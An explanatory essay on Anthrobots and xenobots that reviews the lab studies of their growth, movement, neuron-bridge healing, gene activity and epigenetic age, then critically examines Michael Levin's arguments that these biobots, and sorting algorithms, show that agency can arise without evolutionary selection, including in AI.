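# Anthrobots and Michael Levin's arguments about novel minds

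## How Anthrobots are grown and what has been measured

Anthrobots are small spheres of living human cells that swim by beating their cilia, the hair-like projections on their surface. Gizem Gumuskaya first grew them as a doctoral student in the laboratory of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells determine a body's shape. McCormick's *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* describes an experiment in which Levin's laboratory briefly scrambled the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells, and the worm grew a second head although its genes had not been altered. Such work is part of diverse intelligence, a research programme in which researchers look for problem-solving, memory and goals in any material, with or without a brain. In 2020 Levin and his colleagues made xenobots, moving clusters of cells from frog embryos. Scientific American's *Robots Made from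 Human Cells Can Move on Their Own* reports that some researchers found xenobots unsurprising because amphibians are known for regrowing lost parts. Anthrobots, which followed in 2023, met that objection because their cells come from adult humans and carry an unedited genome. Levin now cites both as agents with abilities that evolution did not select for, and he draws conclusions from them about artificial intelligence and about which beings matter morally.

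A biobot is a self-moving construct made wholly or partly of living cells. Most biobots use muscle to move, but Anthrobots and the constructs in *AggreBots* use cilia. Every Anthrobot starts out as an organoid, a three-dimensional cell culture that reproduces part of an organ's structure. The same ball of cells can be called an organoid or a biobot, depending largely on its purpose. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues, 2025) describes organoids as attempts to copy native tissue, and biobots as a way to bring out forms and functions that evolution has not explored.

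### From donor cell to swimming sphere

*Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthrobots are grown. The team bought frozen cells from the airway lining of adult donors, thawed them and let them multiply in a flat layer. They then seeded the cells, at 30,000 per millilitre, into Matrigel, a protein-rich gel that mimics the material around cells in the body. The culture also contained retinoic acid, a derivative of vitamin A that helps airway cells mature. Over 14 days the cells grew into hollow spheres with cilia on the inside, facing the cavity. Up to this point the procedure is a known way to make airway organoids, and the spheres do not move.

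On day 14 the team dissolved the gel with an enzyme, collected the intact spheres with a strainer and moved them to liquid in a dish that cells hardly stick to. They added retinoic acid every other day. Within about a week cilia covered the outside of many spheres, and these began to swim. New swimmers appeared fastest on day 10 after the move. Anthrobots live for 45 to 60 days and then fall apart.

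The cilia turn outward because of how an airway cell is built. Its base anchors it to the tissue beneath, and its opposite end, the apex, carries the cilia and faces the air. In the gel, the outer cells attach to the surrounding material, so the apical side points into the cavity. The team reasoned that in liquid, with nothing to attach to, the basal cells would migrate inward and the apical layer would replace them on the surface. Staining fits this account, showing far more ciliated cells on the outside on day 7 than on day 0. Thicker culture media also produced smaller spheres and fewer swimmers. Retinoic acid alone cannot be the trigger, because the cells received it in the gel as well. Other laboratories had already used different methods to grow airway spheres with outward cilia, but they grew them as models of the lung and did not study how they behaved.

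In the later study, Gumuskaya and colleagues followed 28 Anthrobots through the 14 days in gel, and 16 stayed as single cells and never grew. Of the 12 that grew, 3 each came from a single cell, as accounts of Anthrobots usually describe, and 9 formed when neighbouring spheres merged.

The sources also disagree about where in the airway the cells come from. The 2023 paper describes them as "bronchial", meaning from the tubes that lead into the lungs, whereas the official announcement, Silver's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells*, says they come from the trachea, or windpipe. The supplier's own page, Lonza's *NHBE*, largely resolves the disagreement. Lonza sells the cells as "Bronchial/Tracheal" and takes them from above the point where the airway divides, so the announcement's description is anatomically reasonable, and "bronchial" is a trade convention.

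### Movement and body shape

Gumuskaya and colleagues tracked 2,281 spheres for three weeks after release from the gel. About half never moved, although most of those had cilia. The spheres ranged from 30 to 500 micrometres across, and the swimmers moved at 5 to 50 micrometres a second. To confirm that cilia drove the movement, the team added ciliobrevin, a drug that stops cilia from beating, and movement dropped sharply.

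They then filmed 197 swimmers for five hours, four or five to a dish, and cut the tracks into 30-second periods. They excluded more than half of these (23,711 of 42,235) as inactive and scored the rest on two indices. Straightness is 1 minus the circular variance of the headings, so a perfectly straight line scores 1. Gyration similarly measures how constant the rate of turning is, and a perfect circle scores 1. A clustering algorithm sorted the periods into six groups, and the team merged two pairs that looked nearly alike, leaving four movement types.

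| Movement type | Share of active periods | Chance that the next 30 seconds are of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | 92.1% |
| Linear | 36% | 80.0% |
| Curvilinear | 19% | 75.3% |
| Eclectic (irregular) | 13% | 39.6% |

Bots almost never switched directly between circling and straight swimming (0.2 to 0.3%). The team concluded that each bot has its own "motility fingerprint". That conclusion fits the circlers better than the other bots. The persistence figures span only half a minute, and if each period depended only on the one before it, a circling bot would have a 44% chance of circling without a break for the next five minutes, while a straight swimmer would have an 11% chance of keeping straight.

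To classify body shapes, the team stained about 350 bots, imaged them in three dimensions and compared them on eight measures of form and cilia. They found three types. The first (125 bots) is small, smooth and spherical, with cilia spread evenly over the surface. The second (24 bots) is the largest and most irregular, and has the most cilia. The third (201 bots) is intermediate in size, with cilia bunched on one side.

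The bots' shape correlated with how they moved. Of the bots that never moved, 62% were of the small, smooth kind. About 85% of the straight swimmers had large, irregular bodies, and 88% of the circlers had cilia on one side. The figures for swimmers come from only 28 bots, 13 straight and 15 circling. The paper is also inconsistent about the other 38% of non-movers. Its results section places them among the large, irregular bots, but its methods section lists no non-movers in that group.

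The team suggests that small spherical bots with cilia all round sit still or wiggle because the pushes from their cilia cancel out. Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh who has written with Levin but took no part in this work, told Scientific American that swimming is more or less inevitable once a sphere with beating cilia is free of its gel. The team showed that shape and movement are correlated but did not establish whether one causes the other. It also looked for left-right symmetry about the line of travel, as in many animals that move straight ahead. Circlers were less symmetrical about their line of travel than about a line at right angles to it (p = 0.048), but the corresponding test on straight swimmers was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Two years later, Gumuskaya and colleagues still did not know what rules govern the motion, and they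 described their tests of whether Anthrobots can follow gradients or learn as ongoing.

### The neuron-scratch experiment

The most widely reported Anthrobot result concerns damaged nerve tissue. Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a flat layer of human neurons from stem cells and scraped away a strip, leaving a gap hundreds of micrometres wide. They first placed single Anthrobots in such gaps. In 17 usable recordings, the bots moved along the scratch, and those that moved faster and circled more strongly touched more of the tissue at its edges. The team used these recordings to study movement and did not measure healing from them.

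For the healing test, the experimenters crowded young Anthrobots into a small dish, where they fused into larger clumps that the team named superbots. Silver adds that the superbots consisted mainly of circlers and wigglers, so that they would not move away. The experimenters placed each superbot across the gap as a bridge touching both sides. Five of the 10 bridges stayed attached to both edges for three days, and neurons had closed the gap under all five by day 3.

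Neurons under these bridges were significantly denser than elsewhere in the scratch, whether close by (p = 0.006) or further off (p = 0.005). Their density did not differ significantly from that of undamaged tissue (p = 0.37). The team calls this full recovery, but a test with five bridges could easily miss a real shortfall. The density figures exclude the five bridges that came loose.

As a control, the team laid a piece of agarose, an inert gel, over scratches for four days, and nothing grew back, so weight and contact alone don't explain the regrowth. But agarose is a weak control, because many kinds of living cells release substances that affect their neighbours. Testing a clump of some other human tissue, or a superbot with its cilia stopped, would show whether the effect depends on anything particular to Anthrobots. The mechanism is unknown, though Levin suspects that the bots send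 signals, perhaps chemical ones, to the neurons at the edge.

In the test, people chose the site, assembled the bridge and set it in place. The neurons beneath this clump of unmodified cells then grew spontaneously, which nobody had predicted. No Anthrobot found a wound or travelled to one to mend it. Popular accounts credit the Anthrobots with more. *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) says they "spontaneously start repairing damaged neural tissue". Scientific American says the researchers set them "wandering" over the damaged layer, after which they helped the neurons regrow.

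### Gene activity and recovery from damage

In the 2025 study, Gumuskaya and colleagues sequenced the RNA of the source cells and of Anthrobots at several ages to find which genes the cells switch on and off as they become Anthrobots. Between the source cells and "day 0" bots, 8,992 of 22,518 transcripts (40%) rose or fell significantly. Tufts University's *A Reset on the Cellular Aging Clock* restated this as "over 9,000 genes".

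This large change was measured at day 0, when a bot has just come out of the gel. Its cilia still face inward, it cannot swim, and the team describes the recipe up to that point as that of an ordinary airway organoid. The 40% therefore measures what happens when dividing cells from a flat culture mature into an organoid. More changes followed between day 0 and day 10, as the spheres turned inside out and began to move. Isolating what is peculiar to Anthrobots would call for a comparison with the same source cells matured into ordinary flat airway tissue. The team made that comparison for cell age, but its published gene results compare Anthrobots only with source cells, with each other at different ages, and with data from human embryos.

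Some of the genes that became more active help to lay out the body in embryos. By day 0 these included *FOXA1* and *FOXA2*, which help to form the inner layer of the embryo, and *BMP7*, which helps to set the back-to-belly axis. *SHH*, a gene for left-right patterning, rose by day 10, although the Tufts article says the left-right genes stayed silent. The team reads this as a partial return to an embryonic programme. But *FOXA1* and *FOXA2* also direct the growth of lung lining, so their activity in maturing airway cells is not very surprising. The team also found that 13.4% of the genes more active at day 0 are active in the morula, the ball of cells that forms a few days after fertilisation. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all human genes are active there, since many genes are active in nearly every cell.

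A related claim is that Anthrobots shift towards "more ancient" genes. The method dates each gene by the broadest group of organisms that shares it, using 19 classes that range from all living things down to primates. Source cells expressed 3,812 genes of the oldest class, day 0 bots 3,987 and day 10 bots 4,004, a rise of about 5%. In the next class, genes shared by all organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the count rose from 1,360 to 1,375 and then 1,398, an increase of just under 3%. The team counted only these two classes, so the published counts cannot rule out a similar rise in the 17 younger ones, which would mean that Anthrobots express more genes of every age rather than shifting towards old ones.

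To test how Anthrobots respond to injury, the experimenters stabbed 23 of them with a hypodermic needle and filmed them. Sixteen returned to their original round shape, 6 recovered partly and 1 did not recover. All the recovery took place within about 20 minutes, with no further change over the next two to three days. Bots that the needle had cut in two stayed in two pieces. Twenty minutes is too short for new cells to grow, so existing tissue must have pulled itself back together. The team attributes the repair to general properties of epithelium, the tissue that lines surfaces in the body, and notes that evolution never selected Anthrobots for self-repair.

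### Epigenetic age as a worked example

The most striking headline from 2025 was that turning into an Anthrobot makes cells younger. The evidence comes from a methylation clock, which estimates age from methyl groups, small chemical tags on DNA that help to control gene activity. *Epigenetic Clocks Predict Animals' True Biological Age* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) describes such clocks, which work because the pattern of tags changes with age. To build a clock, researchers take samples from people of known age and measure how often a tag is present at each of many sites in the genome. They then fit a formula, essentially a weighted sum of those frequencies, that predicts age as closely as possible. Given a new sample, the formula returns the age at which its pattern would be typical. A low reading means that the tags resemble those of a younger person, but the clock does not measure whether the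 cells work better or last longer.

The source cells came from one 21-year-old donor. Gumuskaya and colleagues give one set of readings in the text of the paper and a different set in a figure caption, and do not explain the difference.

| | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Source cells | 25 years | 23.7 years (12 samples) |
| Anthrobots, day 10 | 18.7 years | 19.1 years (6 samples) |
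| Anthrobots, day 25 | 20 years | 20.0 years (3 samples) |
| Same cells grown as flat airway tissue | not given | 25.7 years (3 samples) |
| Fall by day 10 | 6.3 years, or 25% | 4.6 years, or 19% |

Tufts University and the John Templeton Foundation's *Can We Turn Back Time?* both use the larger figure, describing Anthrobots as 25% younger than their cells of origin. The effect is smaller when measured against the donor's real age of 21. In both sets of numbers, the clock puts day 10 Anthrobots about two years below that age and day 25 Anthrobots about one year below it. About 60% of the drop by day 10 came from losing the extra years that the clock had assigned to the source cells in culture.

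Clocks are also noisy. *A Computational Solution to Bolster Epigenetic Clock Reliability for Clinical Trials* (Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) found that technical noise alone moved six major clocks by 3 to 9 years between replicates. *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 clocks and found that most gave consistent readings when a laboratory reran the same blood sample, but much less consistent ones when the same people gave blood again within hours or days, for instance after a meal. A fall of 4.6 to 6.3 years is within the range that noise can produce in a single pair of readings. Averaging over several samples reduces the noise, and the fall reported in the caption is statistically significant (p = 0.0015), so something probably did change, but giving its size as "25%" makes it seem much more certain than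 it is.

The flat-tissue control is the best part of the design. Those cells also matured, but their reading went up, which counts against the idea that maturing is enough to lower it. The study did not test spheres whose cilia still face inward, so we can't tell whether the reading falls when cells form an organoid or only once the organoid can swim.

All twelve samples came from one donor, so the p-value reflects only how repeatable the result is in that person's cells. The experiment shows that the age reading can fall under this protocol. It doesn't show how far the reading would fall in other people's cells, or whether it would fall at all in those of a 70-year-old, where rejuvenation would be of most interest. Levin is also a scientific co-founder of Astonishing Labs, the regenerative-medicine company that supported both Anthrobot studies, which is another reason to want a replication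 from outside the group.

Levin calls his explanation "age evidencing". On this view, cells process information about their surroundings. The idea is that as an Anthrobot forms, the genes that switch on and the mechanical forces involved in taking shape resemble conditions in an embryo. These conditions conflict with the chemical marks of adult life, so the cells revise some of those marks to match. Gumuskaya and colleagues propose the idea as a guide for future experiments, and their study does not test it against a simpler biochemical explanation.

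## Whether their abilities lack an evolutionary history and count as cognition

In *Michael Levin*, an IAI TV interview with Alasdair Craig, Levin said that xenobots and Anthrobots have no "long history of evolutionary selection" for being what they are. On the usual view, an oak genome builds oak leaves because selection shaped it to do so. Xenobots and Anthrobots have ordinary genomes but build something else, so Levin asks where the pattern for it comes from.

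Levin's claim that Anthrobots' abilities lack an evolutionary history could mean that evolution never selected for their bodies, for what the bodies do, or for the parts they are made of. He is right about the bodies. No Anthrobot ever competed with others to leave offspring, and Gumuskaya and colleagues were careful to write in 2025 that selection had never acted on these cells "in this form factor". But selection never acted on skin grafts or two-headed flatworms either, so we can't conclude much from this.

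The parts that produce these abilities do have an evolutionary history. *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) lists four cell types in frog biobots, all of which normally occur in tadpole skin. One carries the cilia, and another releases serotonin, which probably makes the cilia beat faster. Frog embryos of the same age already glide on their cilia. Cilia in the human airway sweep mucus along a fixed surface, and the same beating moves the tissue when it floats free. Wound closure is inherited too. The University of Vermont's *Scientists create next generation living robots* reports that xenobots closed most of a deep cut within five minutes, and quotes Levin calling healing a natural feature of organisms that is "preserved in Xenobot biology".

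Some biologists doubt that even the bodies are new. When the skin-forming region of an early frog embryo is cut out, it rounds up into a ball called an animal cap, which developmental biologists have studied for decades. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* describes their complaint that xenobots are just animal caps with a more exciting name. It replies that the caps are only raw material for a design process in which computers simulate evolution to suggest shapes, and that some xenobots also contain muscle. This reply applies to sculpted xenobots but not to "basal" ones, which nobody sculpts and which most of the recent experiments use. The Niche's *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* (2024), from a blog run by the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, similarly says Anthrobots resemble organoids and calls some accounts of them over the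 top.

In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) from Levin's group acknowledge that basal xenobots are animal caps left to mature, but consider them closer to a "proto-organism" than to a typical organoid because they assemble without a scaffold and move by themselves. These traits are a good reason to study the xenobots' behaviour, but they don't make it independent of evolution.

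### Behaviour that evolution did not select for

Swimming is the simplest case. Gumuskaya and colleagues compare their method with three others that produce airway spheres with outward-facing cilia. Boecking and Walentek grow theirs in a collagen-rich gel for two 14-day periods, adding the signalling proteins R-spondin 2 and Noggin in the second. Stroulios and colleagues gather loose cells into clumps and let them mature in liquid. Wijesekara and colleagues also start from clumps but use either gel or liquid. Gumuskaya's group states in its 2025 paper that all these methods can yield spheres that move by themselves. Since such different methods can give the same result, airway tissue probably forms swimming spheres easily, whatever the experimenter intends.

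Xenobots and Anthrobots also move alike, although xenobots have a frog genome and Anthrobots a human one. A circling xenobot has a 95% chance of still circling in the next period, against 92% for an Anthrobot. For straight swimming, the figures are 67% and 80%. Gumuskaya and colleagues attribute the resemblance partly to "generic laws of morphogenesis", meaning rules of form that don't depend on the species. The resemblance is weaker over longer periods, because small differences compound. If the xenobot figures also refer to half-minute periods, the method used for the earlier estimate gives a xenobot a 60% chance of circling for five minutes, against 44% for an Anthrobot, and a 2% chance of swimming straight for that long, against 11%.

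Frog and human biobots still resemble each other in some ways, which physics or shared inheritance could explain. A small round body with more thrust on one side will turn, whatever its genome, and frogs and humans both inherited ciliated cells. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, but neither requires selection for being a biobot.

Replication is a harder case. When experimenters scatter loose frog skin cells in a dish, xenobots push them into piles, and the piles grow into new xenobots that can do the same. Levin's group reported this in 2021 as "kinematic self-replication", and Levin told IAI TV that he knows of no other animal that reproduces this way. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this ability in frogs. Yet moving bodies tend to sweep loose objects together, embryonic cells stick to one another, and a clump of them rounds up and grows cilia, just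 as an animal cap does. The experimenter supplies the cells, so the new xenobots inherit no genes from the ones that piled them up.

The Niche's *Xenobots* (2021) objected to the "animalification" of this work, including a video that compares xenobots to sheepdogs. A sheepdog changes course according to where the sheep go. To show that xenobots do anything similar, experimenters would have to find that xenobots gather more cells than objects of the same size would if they moved along similar paths regardless of where the cells were.

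Xenobots respond to sound, but the experiment that showed this is poor evidence that frogs lack the same response. Pai and colleagues filmed seven xenobots for ten minutes before, during and after a 300 Hz vibration. The bots swam faster and in straighter lines during the vibration, then went back to rotating. Nine younger xenobots without cilia stayed still, so the vibration wasn't simply shaking the bots about. Five frog embryos of the same age showed no significant change, but the team had given them tricaine, a drug that blocks sensory and motor responses, to stop them from using their muscles. Testing xenobots in the same drug would have made the comparison fairer.

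The idea for the sound test came from gene activity. Pai and colleagues found 1,962 transcripts that were significantly more active in xenobots than in whole embryos. Because a xenobot is nearly all skin and an embryo is not, they removed the transcripts known from embryonic skin. That left 537, including a group linked to the perception of sound and mechanical stimuli. The list of skin genes came from embryos at stage 22 of development, but the xenobots corresponded to stage 35. Any gene that normal skin switches on between those stages would pass the filter and appear specific to xenobots. The team acknowledges the mismatch and notes that skin cells have already specialized by stage 22, but skin from stage 35 embryos would still be the better comparison.

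Many of the genes whose expression rose in xenobots are evolutionarily old and shared by most animals. Levin's group treats this shift as a striking effect of the new body. The shift also ties xenobots more closely to their ancestry, because selection has preserved these genes for hundreds of millions of years.

Levin's stronger argument is that cells can solve problems their ancestors never met. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) describes flatworms placed in barium, a chemical that blocks their potassium channels. Their heads burst, and the worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, after changing the activity of relatively few genes. Flatworms don't encounter barium in nature, so selection can't have prepared them for it specifically. But Levin suggests that the cells may treat barium as another case of overexcitation, a kind of stress they did evolve to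 handle. Selection can produce general abilities, which will have uses they weren't selected for.

Biobots probably work in much the same way. Evolution didn't select for swimming as a sphere in a dish or for piling up cells, but it shaped the components and perhaps also the cells' capacity to cope with unfamiliar conditions. The regrowth of neurons under clumps of Anthrobots is still unexplained, and Gumuskaya and colleagues write that no current model could have predicted it. That leaves open whether the effect comes from ordinary secretions of airway tissue. Levin goes further and looks for the source of such patterns in a non-physical space. To support that, he would need a behaviour that evolved parts and physics together can't explain, and biobots have not yet shown one.

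### How Levin defines agency and cognition

An ability can be cognitive even if it has an evolutionary history, as human memory does. Levin uses "cognition" to mean the processing between perception and action that lets a system use its past and anticipate its future, rather than react only to the present.

Levin treats agency as a matter of degree and holds that experiments must establish how much of it a system has. They do this by finding which way of treating the system gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new target temperature, and the person setting it needn't know how the heating works. An animal can learn from rewards and punishments, and a person may change course after hearing a good argument. Levin calls this range the "axis of persuadability". To show its practical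 value, he gives the example of teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. No one can do this by wiring up the right neurons, but training the pigeon works.

Levin's approach justifies attributing goals to a system only when doing so predicts more than a simpler description would. He denies, for example, that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because basic thermodynamics already predicts everything it does.

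Levin defines a system's cognitive light cone as the size, in space and time, of the largest goals it can pursue, not how far it can see or reach. The term comes from relativity, where a light cone marks the events that a given event can influence. A bacterium follows chemical gradients over tiny distances for a few moments. A rat plans further ahead but can't work towards something two months from now in the next town, whereas people can devote their lives to the state of the planet after their deaths.

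Existing data put Anthrobots near the clock end of the axis. The position of a bot's cilia largely predicts whether it circles or swims straight, and neither Anthrobot paper shows a bot heading for a destination after a disturbance. The best candidate for a goal is the round shape that most bots regained after a needle injury. If that counts, their light cone covers one body, at most half a millimetre wide, and about 20 minutes. But a dented drop of oil also becomes round again, and Levin's criteria for goal-seeking are stricter. They require a system to reach the same state from different starting points and despite interference, whereas Anthrobots that the needle cut in two never rejoined.

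Levin counts even a thermostat as having a minimal goal. By that standard, at least one biobot almost certainly qualifies as an agent, and the more useful question is whether it can be trained.

### Testing a biobot for habituation

Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, explain how to look for learning in an organism whose senses are unknown. They would begin with habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus. Testing for this requires only one stimulus, and hundreds of published experiments are available for comparison.

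The 300 Hz vibration is an obvious stimulus for a basal xenobot. An experimenter could play a ten-second burst every two minutes and count a response whenever the bot speeds up by more than it normally does in silence. Training would end after ten consecutive bursts without a response, a criterion Abramson and Levin use. A second group would swim for the same length of time without vibration to show how much the bots slow down with age, which matters because frog biobots live only nine or ten days.

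A bot may stop responding to a vibration for reasons other than learning. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier's *Learning in Plants* (2016) requires experimenters to rule out fatigue in the effectors (here the cilia) and reduced sensitivity to the stimulus. In a biobot, the vibration might also have damaged the tissue. Three further tests help distinguish these explanations.

| Test once the response has faded | If the bot has habituated | If its cilia are tired | If it is damaged |
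|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, then the same vibration | Response returns | Response returns | Response stays weak |
| A strong, different stimulus, then the same vibration | Response returns without a long rest | Response stays weak | Response stays weak |
| A vibration of clearly different frequency | Response is strong | Response is weak | Response is weak |

Rest alone can't distinguish learning from fatigue, so the other two tests matter more. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes a strong-stimulus test on fruit flies. Researchers exposed flies to an odour until they stopped jumping, then shook some of them hard for 75 seconds. When the odour had come at intervals of a minute or more, the shaken flies jumped more at the next exposure than flies that had only rested. Shaking should not have made tired flies jump more. At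 shorter intervals the shaking made little difference, and the researchers suspected fatigue.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* reports an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of a chamber. They did so less and less over half an hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the back, the rats became more active again, so fatigue alone did not explain the decline.

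Associative learning is a further step, in which an organism connects two events. Abramson and Levin suggest pairing a neutral signal, such as a faint light, with a mild electric shock, and checking whether the organism starts to react to the light. A control group is essential, because the shocks alone might make the bots react to anything. This group receives just as many lights and shocks, but separately. If the paired group gets a trial every ten minutes, the control group gets either a light or a shock every five, in a mixed order, so that the lights come about equally often in both groups.

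### What experiments on biobots have found

In 2021 Abramson and Levin described the learning capacity of xenobots as unknown. Neither Anthrobot paper reports a learning test. An early claim of xenobot "memory" was about a fluorescent switch that researchers had added to the bots. According to SciTechDaily, the switch turns from green to red in light of 390 nanometres, and 3 of 10 bots had turned red after two hours in a dish with one lit spot. The switch didn't affect how the bots behaved. The sound response isn't evidence of memory either, because it ended soon after the vibration did.

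Neurobots are frog biobots with added nerve cells. Fotowat and colleagues placed clumps of neural precursor cells inside animal caps before the caps closed, and the precursors grew into active neurons with branches reaching the surface. The team filmed 46 neurobots and 48 plain biobots for half an hour each and found that the neurobots tended to be more active and to move in more complex ways. The neurobots were also larger and longer, and since shape and movement are correlated in Anthrobots, some of the difference in movement may come from body size and shape rather than nerve signals. The team could not link particular neural activity to particular movements, partly because no two neurobots had the same wiring.

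A drug test gives better evidence that the neurons influence movement. Nanowerk (2026) reports that PTZ, which acts on receptors for the signalling chemical GABA, simplified the movement of nearly all plain biobots but made the movement of most neurobots more complex (p = 0.01). The difference disappeared when the team used plain medium instead of the drug. The neurons therefore seem to have an effect, but more complex movement is not evidence of learning or of a goal.

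The closest result to learning so far concerns basal xenobots, which have no neurons. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*, a preprint whose abstract Cowing (2026) published, describes brief exposures to two substances, an extract of frog embryo cells and ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Both changed the bots' paths and the flow of water around them without changing how the cilia beat. The flow recordings cover four bots for the extract and five for ATP. Each substance also left its own lasting traces in gene activity and physiology. The preprint calls these traces long-term memories, though the abstract does not specify how long they lasted.

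The two traces differ, so general wear and tear is an unlikely explanation. The traces can reasonably be called memory in a broad sense, because a bot's present state carries information about its past. They are not evidence of associative learning, because the bots were exposed to each substance alone, with no second event to associate with it. Habituation would require repeated exposures and a fading response. A good next step would be to give the same bots ATP again and see whether they react differently from bots never exposed to it.

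Lasting changes of this kind are common in ordinary cells. Springer Nature Communities' *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells* describes insulin-producing cells that receive two 20-minute pulses of glucose, 20 minutes apart, and release twice as much insulin during the second. It then raises the question of whether such traces hold enough information to count as memory. A xenobot whose state reliably showed whether it had been exposed to extract, ATP or neither would hold about 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Injured cells leak ATP, and many tissues respond to it as a sign of damage, so frog skin may well have evolved to react to it for some time afterwards.

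Even a clear success in the habituation test would neither strengthen nor weaken Levin's evolutionary premise. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) describes how *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, learns to ignore repeated jolts. Each jolt seems to let calcium into the cell, which activates an enzyme that attaches chemical tags to existing proteins, and the cell becomes less likely to react. Wallace Marshall, who studies *Stentor* at UCSF, thinks brain cells may have inherited this mechanism from earlier cells that could learn on their own. If xenobots or Anthrobots do habituate, their cells may have inherited the ability too.

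## What the biobots imply about agency in AI

Levin argues from biobots to AI in three ways. He says that engineered systems can be agents even though they did not evolve, that simple programs do things nobody wrote into them, and that bodies and machines alike give access to a non-physical space containing kinds of mind. In *Artificial Intelligences* (2025), he complains that debates about AI overlook what biologists have learned from embryos and from building new bodies out of cells. He does not claim that current AI has anything like a human mind. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, a 2024 essay for Noema magazine, he says he is not arguing that today's systems use the processes of self-construction that give living things their agency.

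### Engineered origins

Levin's argument from origin has five steps:

1. Xenobots and Anthrobots are agents, at least to a small degree.
2. Evolution never selected them for being what they are.
3. A system can therefore be an agent without such a history.
4. Engineers, not evolution, produced AI systems.
5. An engineered origin therefore does not rule out agency in an AI system.

In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), Levin asks why evolution should have "an eternal monopoly" on producing systems with preferences and goals. He is right that evolution has no such monopoly, but biobots do little to support this conclusion. If even a thermostat counts as an agent, as it does for Levin, engineers were building agents long before biobots. On a stricter standard, such as one that requires learning from reward, nobody has yet shown that biobots are agents. A better argument is a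 thought experiment in which someone assembles an exact copy of a mouse from raw atoms. The copy would look for food even though it had no ancestors.

The conclusion removes one reason for denying that an AI system is an agent, but it doesn't support the claim that the system is one.

Biobots are a limited guide to agency in AI because the two have different kinds of parts. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin writes that every cell has inherited its own agenda and problem-solving abilities from evolution, while today's AI runs on "reliable but low-agency parts". An Anthrobot shows what happens when cells that are already agents are in a new arrangement, so it can't show what happens when the parts have no goals to begin with.

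Levin says that networks of genes and proteins inside cells can learn, even by Pavlovian conditioning, although they follow simple deterministic laws. If we look at smaller and smaller parts, we must eventually reach some with little or no agency, so agency has to arise from such parts somewhere. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks software can't be an agent simply because of what it is made of. But it doesn't explain how the parts must be organised, and biobots are poorly suited to answering that question because their cells are already organised when the biobots form.

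Language models also differ from biobots in having a kind of selection history. Developers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters so that it predicts human text better, and then usually reward it for doing tasks well. Models don't reproduce during training, but training resembles natural selection in keeping changes that improve performance. It therefore explains a model's fluency much as evolution explains a frog's ability to swim. The closest counterpart to the way xenobots pile up cells would be an ability that training did not target.

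This difference doesn't make agency less likely in language models. Rewarding a system for completing long tasks is a more direct reason to expect goal-directed behaviour than anything biobots have shown. But the difference does make a model's descriptions of its own plans weaker evidence of agency. Levin calls language models chimeras, trained on human writing to imitate people. Such descriptions may only reproduce how people write about their plans, so an experimenter has to look at what the model does.

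### Sorting algorithms that do more than sort

Levin's argument from simple programs goes like this:

1. A sorting algorithm is short, deterministic and completely known.
2. It nevertheless does things that its code does not mention.
3. Knowing a program's code therefore does not tell us everything it will do.
4. AI systems are far more complex, so they too may have abilities and goals that nobody gave them.

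An ordinary sorting program looks at a whole list of numbers and moves them one at a time. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, handed the work to the numbers themselves. Each of 100 "cells" in a row held a number and followed one of three rules:

- **Bubble:** swap with the left neighbour if its number is larger, or with the right neighbour if its number is smaller.
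- **Insertion:** wait until all the cells to the left are in order, then swap with the left neighbour if its number is larger.
- **Selection:** aim for the first place in the row. If the cell there has a larger number, swap with it, however far away it is. If it has a smaller one, aim for the next place along.

Each rule sorts the row, and so does any mixture of them. In a mixture, cells with the same rule unexpectedly tended to gather as the row was sorted, although no cell could detect which rule another cell followed.

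An example with four cells shows how this can happen. In the table, B marks a cell that follows the bubble rule and S marks one that follows the selection rule. The cells take turns in order of their numbers.

| Step | Row | Neighbouring pairs with the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4B 3S 2B 1S | 0 of 3 |
| The 1 swaps with the 4 in first place | 1S 3S 2B 4B | 2 of 3 |
| The 2 swaps with the 3 on its left | 1S 2B 3S 4B | 0 of 3 |

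A cluster forms because the 1 can cross the whole row in a single move, and the cluster breaks up because the final order depends only on the numbers. But clusters also form by chance. If all four cells follow the bubble rule, so that B and S are only labels, sorting takes six swaps, and the row has two matching pairs after the third, fourth and fifth swaps.

Zhang and colleagues ran each mixture 100 times and compared it with a control in which cells had different labels but followed the same rule. They measured clustering as the share of cells whose neighbour has the same label. This share is about 0.5 at the start and end of a run.

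| Mixture | Peak clustering | Peak in control | Difference | Share of the sort completed at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 42% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 21% |

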